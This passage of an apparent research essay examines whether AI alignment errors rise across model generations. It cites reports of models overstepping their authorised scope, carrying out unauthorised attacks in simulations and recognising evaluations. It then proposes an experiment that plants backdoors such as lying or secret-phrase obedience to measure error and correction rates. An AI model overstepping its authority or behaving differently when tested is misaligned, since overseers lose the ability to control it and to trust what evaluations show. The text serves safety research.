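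Those two changes may be connected. Suppose a model gives up on 40% of difficult tasks and oversteps its authority in 5% of the rest, which is 3% of the total. If its successor gives up on only 10% and is otherwise the same, it will overstep in 4.5% of the total. Alignment errors would rise by half, even though the rate of overstepping in tasks the model doesn't give up on is still 5%. The press reports give no failure rates, so we cannot tell how much of the regression this explains.

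The previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, went in the opposite direction, at least on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings can be right because the tests covered different situations, but they don't give a single number to plot. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so a lower failure rate could mean that a model has become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

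Anthropic publishes an overall rating of alignment risk instead. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and refers to the "very low" alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the rating for Opus 5, which is also "very low" but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 had the same rating. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also calls the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

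So Anthropic sees some increase in risk, but this doesn't necessarily mean more alignment errors. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk goes up. On this view, a model that made half as many errors would be twice as risky if each error could do four times as much damage. Because "very low" covers a range, the error rate could also change a lot without changing the rating.

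Public comparisons are also biased because companies hold back some of the models that do badly. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, became known only because OpenAI acknowledged holding it back. A list of released models therefore shows how well training and selection work together, but understates how often training makes alignment worse. Measuring the trend reliably would require running the same private tests on every candidate, including the rejected ones, with the same tools and permissions, and publishing the failure rates.

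### An experiment that would measure both rates

None of these studies measures both rates on the same errors in the same unit. Chen and colleagues report the share of a gap that a search closes, Engels and colleagues the chance of winning a game, Han and colleagues misconduct per round, and Tang and colleagues points of preference per student, so we cannot subtract one from another. Chen and colleagues come closest because they measured both how well AI researchers repair faults and how often those researchers cheat, but the faults and the cheating occurred in different models.

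A suitable experiment could follow a line of small models through ten generations. Each generation would go through the same steps:

1. Developers train a successor to be more capable, partly on data that the present model has written.
2. A separate team makes a copy of the successor and plants 20 flaws in it, such as lying about one subject or obeying a secret phrase.
3. Testers look for flaws in both versions, using private tests that stay the same throughout.
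4. The present model gets a fixed budget to find and remove flaws in both versions, without seeing the private tests or the list of planted flaws.
5. The testers count again, train both versions further on unrelated tasks, and count a third time.

The next generation would descend from the version without planted flaws. The difference between its first count and its parent's last count is the rate of new errors, and the drop after step 4 is the rate of correction, both in flaws per generation. The third count would show how many repairs had only hidden a flaw, a question Chen and colleagues left open.

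Testers can use the planted flaws to estimate how many flaws correction misses. If the present model finds 16 of the 20 planted flaws and 40 natural ones, they can estimate that there were 50 natural flaws in all. This assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Natural flaws are probably harder to find, because people can plant only what they can imagine, so the true number is likely to be higher.

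Some lines should receive no correction, to show how fast errors build up on their own. In others, a person or a model with a different base could do the correcting, or the successors could be much more capable than their correctors. To look for a threshold in the strong sense, the researchers would also vary the number of independent checks. Suppose that each generation adds ten flaws and each check removes 40% of the flaws it is able to find. After ten generations, these are the flaws that remain:

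| Checks per generation | If checks can find every flaw | If checks cannot find one new flaw in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 20.1 |

In the middle column, doubling the number of checks soon makes flaws very rare. In the last column, extra checks hardly help, and the number of flaws still grows by two per generation. A single generation would contain only two flaws that the checks cannot find, and an experiment could easily overlook them, so experiments should follow the line for many generations.

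Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each AI researcher, so running five of them for 48 hours in each of ten generations would cost about $9,600, plus the computing time for training. Researchers could afford to repeat the experiment with many lines, which they would need to do because any one line can drift by chance.

Small models may not develop the flaws that matter most in large ones, such as a stable hidden aim, and deliberately planted versions of these flaws may be poor imitations. Measuring rare errors also takes many tests. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases.
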